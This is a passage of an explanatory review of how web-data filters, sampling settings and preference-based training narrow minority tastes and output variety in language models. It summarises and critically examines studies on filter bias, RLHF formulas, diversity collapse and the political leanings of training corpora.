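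The school newspapers were not a random sample, because every school used the same website template, and the neighbourhood figures explained only 14% of the variation between schools. The study suggests that the filter selects for resemblance to news and encyclopedias rather than for wealth itself, though rich and urban schools produce such writing somewhat more often.

### Ten filters on 10.3 million websites

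*AboutMe* extends the test to adults and to more filters. Lucy and colleagues used each site's "about" page to work out the site's subject, location and owner's occupation, then ran the filters on a different page from the same site. They tried Gopher's rules, five quality scorers and four language identifiers. Gopher's rules have fixed cutoffs, and the gaps between the groups these rules removed most and least were as follows.

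| | Removed most | Removed least | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Fashion and women's brands, 47% | Law, 19% | 28 points |
| Occupation | Jewellery designers, 42% | Counsellors, 16% | 26 points |
| Region | Eastern Asia, 31% | Northern Europe, 26% | 5 points |

The losses among designers and illustrators are less worrying than they look. Many of the pages the researchers read from heavily filtered subjects listed product names or specifications and had probably relied on pictures. Removing a jeweller's page with thirty words under a photograph loses little text, but a model trained without such pages will still learn less about how jewellers describe their work.

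For the other nine filters, the researchers tried a lenient setting that removed roughly the lowest-scoring tenth of pages, so any group that lost more than a tenth did worse than average. The GPT-3-style classifier removed 33% of home inspectors' pages and 24% of realtors'. A classifier that used only Wikipedia as its examples of good text removed about 20% of pages by dental assistants and about 20% of those by people who called themselves "momma". The classifier that used pages cited by Wikipedia instead removed the largest shares from quilters (25%) and crafters (24%).

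In a strict setting that kept only the top-scoring tenth of pages, the classifier based on Reddit links kept 43% of game developers' pages and 35% of data scientists', while the Wikipedia classifier kept 33% of sopranos'. Across all occupations, pages by people in more prestigious jobs tended to get higher quality scores, but the correlations were weak, at around 0.2.

The filter's strictness matters more than these lists suggest. When the Reddit-based classifier removed the bottom tenth of pages, real estate fell only from 1.9% of the pages to 1.7%. When it kept only the top tenth, news and media rose from 1.4% to 4.5%. Some recent corpora keep only 1–2% of the crawl, which is much closer to the strict setting, so an audit of a lenient filter could miss most of the distortion.

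Language identifiers produced the clearest regional gap. One of them, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove pages from Eastern Asian English-language sites as pages from Northern European ones. Subject matter explains some of the gap, since 29% of the Eastern Asian sites belonged to a single group about industrial equipment. But pages from Asia still had the lowest English scores after the researchers allowed for subject and length. Some of these pages contained a second language, while others were entirely in English but included names of people, products and places that the program did not classify as English. A country's wealth did not reliably predict its pages' scores.

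Overall, every filter kept a larger share of individuals' pages than of organisations'. The researchers had guessed the opposite, because organisations have editors to polish their prose. Gopher's rules removed 25.9% of individuals' pages and 28.3% of organisations', and under the strict setting the GPT-3-style classifier kept 15% of individuals' pages and 8% of organisations'. This is mildly good news for anyone worried about personal taste, because it suggests that filters do not simply favour corporate writing. They may still favour certain individuals, such as those who write at length about music or politics.

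These results are all averages over very mixed groups. Subject, region, length and the other factors together explained at most 17.5% of the variation in any filter's scores, so a filter can easily keep one quilter's page and remove another's.

### Text about people

The audits so far mostly concern who wrote a page, but Stranisci and Hardmeier studied whom a page mentions. They found about 128,000 mentions of named people in each of five samples of Common Crawl. They looked up each person's gender and origin in Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia, and applied seven filters to the text around each mention.

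C4's blocklist removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men. The figures were lower for people from formerly colonised countries or minorities, at 3% for women and 1.6% for men. Part of the gap between the sexes arose because the most common occupation among the Western women removed was pornographic actor. A list of hate terms did less damage, but its mistakes were odder, with "married to" among its five most frequent matches.

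Quality filters had the opposite effect to the blocklist, and a much larger one. A classifier based on Reddit-linked pages removed 44.6% of the mentions of Western men and 33.1% of those of Western women. Based on Stranisci and Hardmeier's counts, women made up 21.5% of all mentions before filtering, 21.2% after the blocklist, and 24.7% after the quality filter. A developer who used both filters might well end up with a corpus in which women's share of mentions was higher than before, even though the blocklist alone lowers it. The method covers only people with Wikidata entries, who are not representative of the general population.

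*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, June 2026) is a newer audit that includes transgender people. It tested four filters and three guardrails, which are models that check requests and answers for harmful content while a chatbot is in use. The percentages below are the share of sentences each system flagged.

| System | Cisgender mentions | Transgender mentions |
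|---|---|---|
| C4's blocklist (filter) | 48.5% | 76.8% |
| Hatebase slur list (filter) | 5.7% | 3.5% |
| Dolma toxicity classifier (filter) | 23.0% | 20.5% |
| HateBERT (filter) | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Llama Guard (guardrail) | 21.5% | 38.1% |
| MD-Judge (guardrail) | 33.0% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3Guard (guardrail) | 43.6% | 68.3% |

The researchers computed these rates only among sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, so the first row does not mean that the blocklist deletes three-quarters of all sentences about transgender people. Suppose that 10,000 sentences mention each of two groups. The filters flag 100 sentences about the first group, 77 of them through the blocklist, and 200 about the second, 97 of them through the blocklist. The blocklist's rate is 77% for the first group and 48.5% for the second, even though it removed more sentences about the second. Without the number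 of unflagged sentences about each group, the table can't show which group loses more.

The four filters' rates for cisgender mentions add up to 77%, but they should add up to at least 100% if each sentence was flagged by at least one filter. Perhaps the researchers used one threshold to choose the sentences and another to compute the rates.

The table does support a narrower conclusion about sentences that at least one filter rated as suspicious. Among these, the blocklist and all three guardrails flagged transgender mentions about one and a half times as often as cisgender ones, or slightly more, but the other three filters did not.

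The regional results are even weaker evidence. Llama Guard flagged 95.9% of sentences mentioning Central America and 6.5% of those mentioning Western Europe, and the blocklist flagged 99.3% of the Central American ones. Rates that close to 100% could come from a few sites repeating similar advertisements. Only ten of the seventeen regions had the 50 sentences required for analysis, and Eastern Europe's percentages are consistent with a sample of as few as 63 sentences.

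Stranisci and colleagues also asked two linguistics students which of 500 sentences they would remove. The students would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged. One filter, for example, flagged a sentence about how doctors examine warts. But the researchers deliberately picked many sentences on which filters and guardrails disagreed, so the 88.5% probably doesn't hold for flagged text in general.

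Two students are also too few to represent public opinion, and they did not always agree (kappa was 0.46). One reason they gave for keeping an advertisement for call girls in Hyderabad was that sex workers might otherwise feel unrepresented. Other readers, or a developer building a homework tool, could reasonably have removed it.

### From removed pages to a finished model

Dodge and colleagues wrote that a model trained without text from and about minorities would perform poorly on such text. That is plausible, but they did not train a model to check, and none of the other audits described so far included such a test. By their figures, the filters removed about 185,000 documents labelled African American English and left about 255,000 in C4. Whether the removed documents would have helped depends on what was in them and on how much a model gains from more examples when it already has about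 255,000. Another hundred thousand pages of song lyrics, for example, might do little to help a model answer a question about a rent increase.

The rates for separate filters also can't be added together. If each of two filters removes 30% of a group's pages, the combined loss could be anywhere from 30%, if they remove the same pages, to 60%, if they remove different ones. Lucy and colleagues tested their filters one at a time, but developers run filters in sequence, then mix the data and post-train the model. To measure a filter's effect on users, researchers have to train two models that differ only in that filter, as some have done with an English filter for models that learn from images and captions.

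### Whether developers need filters at all

The main argument for filtering is that a developer with a fixed budget can usually get better test scores by choosing pages carefully, since training on a page of spam takes as much computing as training on a page of the same length about kidney disease. The other argument is that people do not want a model that writes abuse. Stranisci and colleagues cite experiments by Longpre and colleagues (2024) in which filtering out toxic text made a model produce less of it but also lowered its test scores.

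The second argument gives little support for quality filters. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's test, the Reddit-based classifier kept 55% of all sentences but 69% of those the harm filters had flagged, so the remaining text was, by that measure, more toxic than before.

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, challenge the first argument. They drew random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens from Common Crawl and trained models of 15 million to 7 billion parameters on them, often repeating the same text many times. For the smallest sample, they compared models trained on the unfiltered text with models trained on five filtered versions. The loosest filter kept 50% of the text, an English-only filter kept 28%, and the strictest, a recipe called DCLM-Baseline, kept 2%. They judged each model mainly by how well it predicted text from three other English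 collections.

The unfiltered text came last when models were trained with little compute. At 15 million parameters, the model trained on it never caught up with those trained on four of the five filtered versions, however long it trained. But at 330 million parameters and above, the unfiltered text beat all five versions after enough training. The strictest version had only about 14 million tokens left, but the unfiltered text still beat it when the researchers increased it to 100 million.

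Junk text added on purpose did surprisingly little harm. A 330-million-parameter model trained on the original text plus twice as much text from pages with their words in random order eventually did better than one trained on the original text alone. A large enough model may be able to separate junk from the rest of what it learns, and a page with scrambled words still shows which words occur together.

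Unfiltered text pulls ahead only with enough computing, and larger samples require more. A model with a billion parameters needed about one pass through the smallest sample before unfiltered text beat RefinedWeb, a moderately strict filtering recipe, but about ten passes through the 10-billion-token sample. Extending the trend to a pool of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues predict that unfiltered text would win at around 10^30 arithmetic operations. They estimate that the largest training runs use about 5 × 10^26, or about 2,000 times less. The prediction is a long extrapolation from samples less than a ten-thousandth the size of that pool, and the researchers expect filtering to remain important while computing is scarce.

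The study gives developers no reason to drop their filters now, but it does undermine the idea that the discarded text is worthless. The English filter would have removed nearly three-quarters of the unfiltered pool, yet a large enough model predicted English better when trained on the whole pool. As computing power grows, the best cutoff should become looser, and pages that narrowly fail today would be the first to be included.

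Mohri and colleagues did not measure whether their models wrote more abuse, which blocklists are meant to prevent. They also did not test the kinds of writing that filters remove most. Their three test collections were C4, FineWeb-Edu, and a set of machine-written texts. FineWeb-Edu had the smallest share of AAL of any corpus in Deas and colleagues' audit. Unfiltered text helped even with these collections. It might help more with a quilter's blog or a page in two languages, but nobody has tested this at the same scale.

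## Mathematical reasons why a minority taste can shrink further in training

Crawlers and filters determine how much of a minority taste enters the corpus. The taste's share can fall again when a model learns from that corpus and when the model generates text. A few formulas describe much of this second loss, so an example with round numbers can show how large it might be.

Suppose a corpus contains thousands of replies to amateur poets who asked for feedback. Warm praise makes up 70% of the replies and blunt criticism makes up 30%. During pretraining, the model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. It then incurs a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that actually came next. If it gives warm replies a probability of q, its average penalty is

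−0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

The penalty is lowest, at 0.611, when q is 0.7. It rises to 0.765 at q = 0.9 and is infinite at q = 1, because the model would then give zero probability to blunt replies, which occur 30% of the time. A perfect predictor therefore writes 70% warm replies and 30% blunt ones. Learning to predict does not shrink the minority taste below its share of the corpus, though that share may differ from its share of the population.

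In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) prove a similar result for models that are close to perfect. They measure variety by the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same request match. For the poets, it is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. The model's collision probability can differ from the data's by at most the square root of the model's excess penalty. If the excess is 0.01, the model's collision probability is at most 0.58 + √0.01 = 0.68, so neither kind of reply can make up more than 80% of its answers.

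They also trained four small chat models further on people's answers to three large surveys. Before this training, answers from three of the four models typically matched each other 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as the respondents' answers did. With enough survey data, all four came close to the human level. On programming problems, some models started out more varied than the human programmers, so a loss of variety is not inevitable. However, a model can have the right amount of variety and still have the wrong tastes, because one that wrote 30% warm replies and 70% blunt ones would have the same collision probability, 0.58, as one that did the reverse.

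### Sampling

A model's probabilities do not fully determine what users see, because developers usually adjust them before the model picks its next token. The most common adjustment is temperature, written T. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. For two options with probabilities p and 1 − p, the first one's new probability is

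p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T))

At a temperature (T) of 1, the probabilities don't change. At T = 0.5, the program squares each probability, so 0.7 and 0.3 become 0.49 and 0.09, and the split after rescaling is about 84/16. As T approaches 0, the split approaches 100/0 because the model almost always picks the most likely option. Rarer tastes lose proportionally more. At T = 0.5, a 30% taste falls to about 16%, while a 5% taste falls to about 0.3%.

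Another common setting, top-p, keeps the most likely options until their probabilities add up to at least p and discards the rest. With top-p at 0.9, a 70/30 split stays the same, but a 95/5 split becomes 100/0.

These calculations treat each taste as one option, but the result can change when a taste is spread over several wordings. Suppose the blunt replies, 30% of the total, all open with the same word, while the warm ones open with ten different words, each with a probability of 7%. The blunt opening is then the most likely. Always choosing the most likely word would produce only blunt replies, and sampling at T = 0.5 would make about 65% of replies blunt. Low temperatures favour the most common wording, so they can benefit a minority that uses a stock phrase.

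A temperature above 1 makes the split more even, but it also makes incoherent text more likely, and it may not be enough. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested instruction-tuned models on prompts where every option should have been equally likely. More than 94% of calls gave the same option. On some prompts the gap between the options' scores exceeded 14, which means odds of over a million to one. Even at a temperature of 2, the odds would be about 1,100 to one. Post-training had evidently changed the probabilities themselves.

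### Training on people's choices

Reward models usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each response a reward r and assumes that

probability of choosing A over B = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

If raters choose the warm reply 70% of the time, its reward must be higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The gap is the same whether 70% of people always want warmth or everyone wants it 70% of the time.

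A model trained only to maximise this reward would write nothing but warm replies. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, point out that the same would happen if only 51% of raters preferred them. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is a number called beta multiplied by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones. The best possible result is then

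new probability = starting probability × exp(reward / beta) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives this in a few lines. The exponential of a number is never zero, so any response that the starting model could produce keeps some probability, though it may be tiny.

For the poets, training multiplies the starting odds by exp(0.85/beta). The table gives the share of warm replies after training when 70% of raters prefer them.

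| Beta | Model starts at 70% warm | Starts at 50% | Starts at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 70% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 93% | 84% | 70% |
| 0.1 | 99.99% | 99.98% | 99.95% |

A model that starts out giving blunt replies 30% of the time has already learned the raters' 70/30 split from the corpus, so training on their choices counts the same majority a second time. At beta = 1, this has the same effect as sampling at temperature 0.5. At beta = 0.1, the model writes one blunt reply in about 11,000.

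Researchers disagree about why a minority taste shrinks. Xiao and colleagues blame the penalty, because it carries the starting model's leanings into the result even when the reward model represents the raters perfectly. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the shrinkage to maximising average reward and treats the penalty as counteracting it. Both explanations fit parts of the table. At beta = 1, a model that starts at 50/50 ends up matching the raters' split exactly, so any error comes from the starting split. At beta = 0.1, the starting split hardly matters and the reward causes nearly all the error.

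Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the penalty with a bonus for spreading probability across responses. The optimal probabilities are then proportional to exp(reward), which gives 70/30 whatever the starting model. In practice, they had to restrict the method to responses that resemble natural language. It reduced the mismatch with the reward model by 41% in a model with 1.3 billion parameters and by 29% in one with 7 billion, so most of the mismatch remained.

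Losses in training also compound those from crawling and filtering. In the first section's invented example, a group made up 10% of the population but 2.7% of the corpus. Suppose that all its members share a taste that nobody else has, and that they make up 10% of the raters. At beta = 1, their taste would appear in 0.3% of default outputs. Recruiting raters fairly would not undo the shortage in the corpus, because the formula multiplies the group's share of the corpus by its share of the raters.

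These figures assume that training reaches the optimum, and developers may stop well before that. Xiao and colleagues reply that a model stopped early has still been trained toward a biased target. The values of beta are also only illustrative, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving beta. The safest conclusion is that when the starting model and the raters lean the same way, the optimum leans further than either if beta is 1 or below.

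### Raters who disagree

When raters compare more than two kinds of reply, pooling their choices is no longer the same as taking a majority vote. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study hidden context, meaning anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the rater is. They prove that a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on pooled choices ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average.

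Suppose 60% of raters rank a warm reply first, a mixed one second and a blunt one last. The other 40% rank the mixed reply first, the blunt one second and the warm one last.

| Reply | Beats warm | Beats mixed | Beats blunt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Mixed | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Blunt | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The mixed reply gets the highest reward, although most raters prefer the warm one. The warm reply would have come first if the developers had not shown raters any blunt replies. Pooling can therefore help a minority by favouring a compromise, but the outcome depends on which responses the raters see. Those responses are often too alike to include the one a minority would like best.

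Raters can also gain by misreporting their tastes. If the 60% pretended to like the mixed reply least, its average would fall to 40% and the warm reply would win.

Comparisons also don't record how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions, most of them from well-off families. Most raters prefer answers that omit the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. If 80% of students are well off and lose 1 unit of benefit from reading about the grant, while the other 20% gain 50, mentioning it would bring an average gain of 9.2 units, but the reward model would learn to omit it. The researchers prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

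They also identify conditions under which pooling is harmless. If disagreement is just independent random noise of the same kind for every response, the reward model ranks responses by average benefit. The grant example does not meet this condition because the value of hearing about the grant varies so much between students.

Their own method estimates a range of values for each response instead of a single number. They tested it on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. In one version, the responses explained 89% of the variation in value for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the two were combined. A developer could use such a drop to detect that raters disagree, but not to decide which of them to satisfy.

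### One reward for groups that conflict

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, calculate what a group loses when it has to share a reward model. They compare the reward it would get from a model trained for that group alone with the reward it gets from the shared one. The loss is at least a constant multiplied by

difference × (1 − share) / beta²

Here "share" is the fraction of the preference data that comes from the group, and "difference" measures how much the group's choices depart from other people's. The proof assumes that a reward is a weighted sum of a response's features, and that the group differs more from the others than the others differ from one another.

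Although Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result, the formula only fairly weakly supports the idea that small groups suffer most. When a group's share falls from 50% to 10%, its minimum loss rises by only 80%. An 80% majority also has a minimum loss, which is a quarter of the minimum for the other 20%. The theorem mainly shows that every group must lose something when their preferences conflict.

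Their experiments show a larger disadvantage for minorities. They used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of raters, trained a single reward model on their pooled choices, and varied the ratio between the groups. With equal groups, the reward model correctly predicted 70% of the choices made by the group that later became the minority. This fell to 49% when the other group was twice as large, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing, and to 42% when it was ten times as large. Accuracy for the majority stayed around 72% in the unequal cases.

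The proposed remedy trains several reward models, assigning each rater to the one that best predicts that rater's choices. It retrains each reward model on its own raters and repeats the process until the groups settle. It then trains the language model in small steps, each raising the reward for whichever group is currently worst off. In one test, where the majority outnumbered the minority ten to one, the model trained by the ordinary method beat the original model 55% of the time by the majority's standards and 45% by the minority's. The model trained by the new method won 57.5% and 60% of the time. GPT-4 judged these contests on only 50 prompts, so small differences mean little.

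In another experiment, 80% of the simulated raters wanted film reviews to be positive and 20% wanted them to be short. The ordinary method produced long, positive reviews, while the new one produced short, positive ones that suited both groups. This worked because a review can be both short and positive. But no single reply can satisfy both a poet who wants only praise and one who wants only criticism. In that case, if each group's reward is the share of replies it likes, the new method would produce a 50/50 mix of praise and criticism.

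It is also technically difficult to decide which group is worst off, because the Bradley–Terry model fixes only the differences between rewards. Adding 5 to all of one group's rewards would change none of that group's predicted choices, but it could make the group look better off than the other, which training would then favour.

### Familiar text

Raters may also favour familiar writing whatever else they like. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and draw on psychological research showing that people tend to like what is familiar and easy to process. They model a rater's reward as the response's true value plus alpha times the logarithm of its probability under the starting model. Substituting this into the formula for the best result gives

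new probability ∝ (starting probability)^(1 + alpha/beta) × exp(true value / beta)

Any positive alpha makes common responses more common, even among responses of equal value. If warm and blunt replies were equally good and alpha were 0.57, a 70/30 split in favor of warm replies would become 79/21 at beta = 1 and 99.7/0.3 at beta = 0.1. This would happen even if most raters did not prefer warmth.

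The figure of 0.57 comes from 6,874 pairs of responses, each pair answering the same prompt and rated equally correct. Zhang and colleagues measured how probable each response was under two pretrained models and found that raters judged the more probable ones more helpful. Alpha was 0.57 with one model and 0.65 with the other. This is decent evidence that raters favour typical text, but typical text may also be clearer, which would be a good reason to find it more helpful. The researchers measured probability per token, whereas the formula uses the probability of a whole response, so the percentages above are only a rough guide.

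Typicality bias would further disadvantage an underrepresented group. "Typical" here means typical of the corpus, so raters would give lower rewards to a style that filters had made rare, even if they had no opinion about it.

Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to ask the model for several responses at once, each with a probability. In creative writing, this made outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as asking for one at a time. The probabilities may be unnecessary, since *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for all the answers without them worked about as well, and sometimes better.

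### What real models produce

If these mechanisms are strong, models should repeat themselves when a request has many good answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai et al., 2025) tested this with 100 open-ended requests from real conversations. Each model answered every request 50 times at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9. The researchers converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculated how similar the lists were, with 1 as the maximum.

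The average similarity between a model's answers to the same request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word. Most models compared time to a river when asked for a metaphor about it.

High similarity is hard to interpret without knowing how similar varied answers would be. Jiang and colleagues give a reference range of 0.1 to 0.2 for randomly paired responses, but they concede in their revised text that this is not a matched baseline. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, looked at pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20–32% of them exceeded 0.8, compared with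 61% of all pairs from the same request in one of Jiang and colleagues' tests. So the repetition is real, but much of the similarity comes from answering the same question.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that 80.5% of 750 new answers compared time to a river. People have made this comparison since antiquity, but nobody knows what share of them would make it if asked today, so the figure could exaggerate a majority taste or copy one accurately. The researchers tried to collect human answers, but came to suspect that language models had written most of them.

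Jiang and colleagues also collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 responses, and 25 choices for each of 500 pairs. Reward models matched the average human judgment less well when raters disagreed or when responses were about equally good. This is only weak evidence that a single reward represents disagreement badly, because when raters are evenly split, the average is mostly noise and even an ideal reward model would correlate poorly with it.

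A more direct check is to measure variety after each stage of training, as *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) did for two versions of *Olmo 3* with 7 billion parameters. The Think version reasons at length before answering, while the Instruct version answers directly. Both learn first from example answers, then from preference data, and finally from reinforcement learning, which rewards good results. The table shows how much the variety of meaning changed at each stage across 15 tasks, in percentage points of the pretrained model's variety.

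| Version | Example answers | Preference data | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

The largest losses of variety came before any training on preferences, so the formulas for reward training cannot be the main explanation in these models. Preference data did still remove over a third of the variety that Instruct had left. Some of the lost variety was wrong answers, and losing those does no harm. But Think lost 78% of its variety on prompts about contested values, one of its largest losses.

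Karouzos and colleagues suspect that the narrowness came from the example answers used in training. Two other language models wrote all of Think's example answers, while Instruct's came from a wider range of sources. If they are right, Think reproduced its training examples faithfully, as a good predictor should, but those examples were already narrow.

Repeating this process could shrink the minority's share further. Suppose each new model learns only from the previous one's replies, sampled at T = 0.5. The share of warm replies in the training data would rise from 70% to 84%, then 97%, then 99.9%. If half the data for each model were still the original replies, the share would settle at about 83%. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) reviews proofs of the same general pattern, in which variety collapses when model output replaces human text but remains stable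 when developers add model output to the human text they already have. The review also cites an argument that small languages and marginalised communities may be harmed first, because their text is already rare.

### When the model knows who is asking

All these calculations concern default output, but users can also say what they want, and the starting probabilities and the rewards both depend on the request. If a poet asks for blunt criticism, and the starting model replies bluntly to such requests 95% of the time and raters prefer blunt replies to them 95% of the time, training at beta = 1 raises the share of blunt replies to 99.7%, through the same mechanism that suppressed the minority taste in default output.

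This reply also raises a question about the benchmark. Suppose that 70% of poets want praise, 30% want criticism, and each asks once.

| What the model does | Poets who want praise and get it | Poets who want criticism and get it | All poets satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always praises | 100% | 0% | 70% |
| Praises 70% of the time, at random | 70% | 30% | 58% |
| Praises half the time, at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |
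| Matches each poet's taste | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A model that reproduces the corpus's split between tastes satisfies fewer people than one that always follows the majority, because many poets get replies suited to someone else's taste. Random variety is more useful when one person asks for twenty ideas, or when a researcher uses a model to simulate a population. Someone who wants one suitable answer benefits more from a model that can find out what they like.

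Some evidence suggests that modelling users separately helps. Fu, Pang and Kawahara (2025), in *Minority-Aware Satisfaction Estimation in Dialogue Systems via Preference-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, predicted how people would rate replies in 1,300 emotional support conversations. Accounting for individual and group preferences improved the predictions, especially for underrepresented users. However, they defined the minority as users who gave high ratings at most 60% of the time, which may have grouped together people with quite different tastes who were merely harder to please. They also predicted satisfaction only with existing replies and did not test whether a model could write better ones.

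A model can also fail to find out what users want. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) describes a model trained by reinforcement learning to ask about users' preferences before helping with a medical problem. The eight test users included a teacher who wanted visual aids and a researcher who wanted citations. The model asked all eight the same three questions, about hands-on checking, storytelling and preventing errors.

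## Tracing what models say back to their training data

The formulas for sampling and reward training show how a model could underrepresent a minority taste, but they can't show where a real model's answers came from. To find that out, researchers have to search the model's training data, which few developers publish. Without that data, it is hard to tell which of several explanations is right. For example, chatbots from China answer political questions differently from other chatbots. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* considers two possible reasons. Chinese companies may be obeying regulations, or their models may have learned from Chinese text that decades of censorship had already shaped. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* describes a similar problem elsewhere, since a developer's region affects its training data, the languages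 it supports and its moderation rules all at once.

Most of the research below uses models with public corpora, which tend to be smaller or older than the leading commercial ones. The weakest study design is correlation, in which researchers measure the same thing in a corpus and a model and check whether the results match. They may match because something else influenced both. Attribution is stronger because researchers look for specific documents that could have taught the model a particular answer, but the model might have given that answer without them. The strongest design is retraining. Researchers train two models that differ only in their data, so any difference in output larger than chance must come from the data. Retraining is expensive, and most of these experiments use small models or change only the last part of training.

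### Political views in corpora and models

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) compared the political views in several corpora with those of the models trained on them. Their 2026 revision covers Olmo 3, Falcon2 and Pythia, three model families with separate corpora. They drew random samples of 145,000 to 474,000 English documents from each dataset, leaving out collections of code and mathematics. Two language models then labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

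| Dataset | Use | Left | Right | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3, main pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3, end of pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Dolci SFT | Olmo 3, example answers | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
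| Dolci DPO | Olmo 3, preference data | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

Every dataset had more left-leaning than right-leaning documents, though about 94% or more of each dataset was neutral. The left-leaning documents dealt more with minority rights, renewable energy and affordable housing, and the right-leaning ones more with taxes, Christianity and gun laws.

To find the models' own views, Ceron and colleagues used 239 statements from European websites that help voters choose a party. One was that childcare should be free for at least three days a week. Each statement had six wordings, which the researchers combined with 12 sets of instructions and ran 30 times, giving 2,160 answers per statement. They averaged the answers into a score for each of eight policy issues, from −1 (always opposed) to 1 (always in favour). For the corpora, another language model judged whether documents supported or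 opposed each policy, and the score was

(supporting − opposing) / (supporting + opposing)

With 300 supporting documents and 100 opposing ones, for example, the score would be 0.5.

Across the eight issues, the correlation between a model's scores and its data's scores averaged 0.88 over seven comparisons. Five of these involved versions of Olmo 3, with correlations from 0.91 to 0.96. Falcon2's correlation was 0.88. Pythia's was 0.66, which could be due to chance, and many of its answers were unusable.

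The correlations are imprecise because they rest on only eight issues. The 95% confidence interval for Falcon2 runs from 0.46 to 0.98. A bigger problem is that the four pretraining corpora have very similar scores, with an average correlation of 0.96. Falcon2 would probably match the Pile, which it wasn't trained on, almost as well as it matches its own corpus. The study therefore can't show whether a model's views came from its own training data or from another source with the same profile. Both sets of scores could also reflect how the issues are defined, since few people explicitly write against "environmental protection".

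A high correlation also doesn't mean that the views a model expresses are only as strong as those in its training data. If the documents scored 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on three issues and the model scored 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the correlation would be perfect, although the model would be much more one-sided. The correlation of 0.88 is therefore compatible with the sharpening that reward training can cause.

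The document labels contain errors too. On news articles that people had labelled, the classifier found 59% of the left-leaning ones and 75% of the right-leaning ones, which suggests that the true imbalance is larger than the table shows. It also gave a political label to 14% of neutral articles. This error rate must be lower on ordinary web pages, because the classifier labelled only 6% of Dolma 3 as political. But if it mislabelled 2% of neutral pages, they would still make up about a third of the pages it labelled political.

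Ceron and colleagues checked the direction of the imbalance by counting pages from 94 popular US news outlets. In the three corpora that record web addresses, left-leaning outlets supplied 80–86% of these pages. This is weaker support than it seems, because 74 of the 94 outlets counted as left-leaning, so the share would have been 79% even if every outlet had supplied the same number of pages.

The researchers describe their finding as an association, not a cause. At least for Olmo 3, though, the timing suggests that the leanings began in pretraining. The pretrained model already leaned the same way as the finished one on all eight issues, before it had seen any of the more lopsided post-training data. Someone who wanted to change those leanings would probably have to look at pretraining as well as the raters.

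### Food and clothing for 110 cultures

Tracing a model's outputs to its training data requires outputs specific enough to search for. In *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, Li, Goel and colleagues (2024) asked OLMo-7B, an earlier model in the Olmo series, to complete sentences about what a neighbour of a given nationality probably likes to eat at dinner or is probably wearing. They collected 300 completions on each topic for each of 110 cultures. Another language model extracted 2,370 different foods and 1,002 kinds of clothing from the completions. Li and colleagues then searched Dolma, OLMo-7B's training corpus, using a method they call MEMOED, short for "memorization from pretraining document".

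For example, a document links biryani, a rice dish, to India if it mentions both within 2,048 tokens, the longest stretch of text the model could process at once, and mentions India or Indians at least as often as all the other cultures combined. If it mentions India less often than the others combined but at least half as often, it still counts if India and biryani appear within two sentences of each other.

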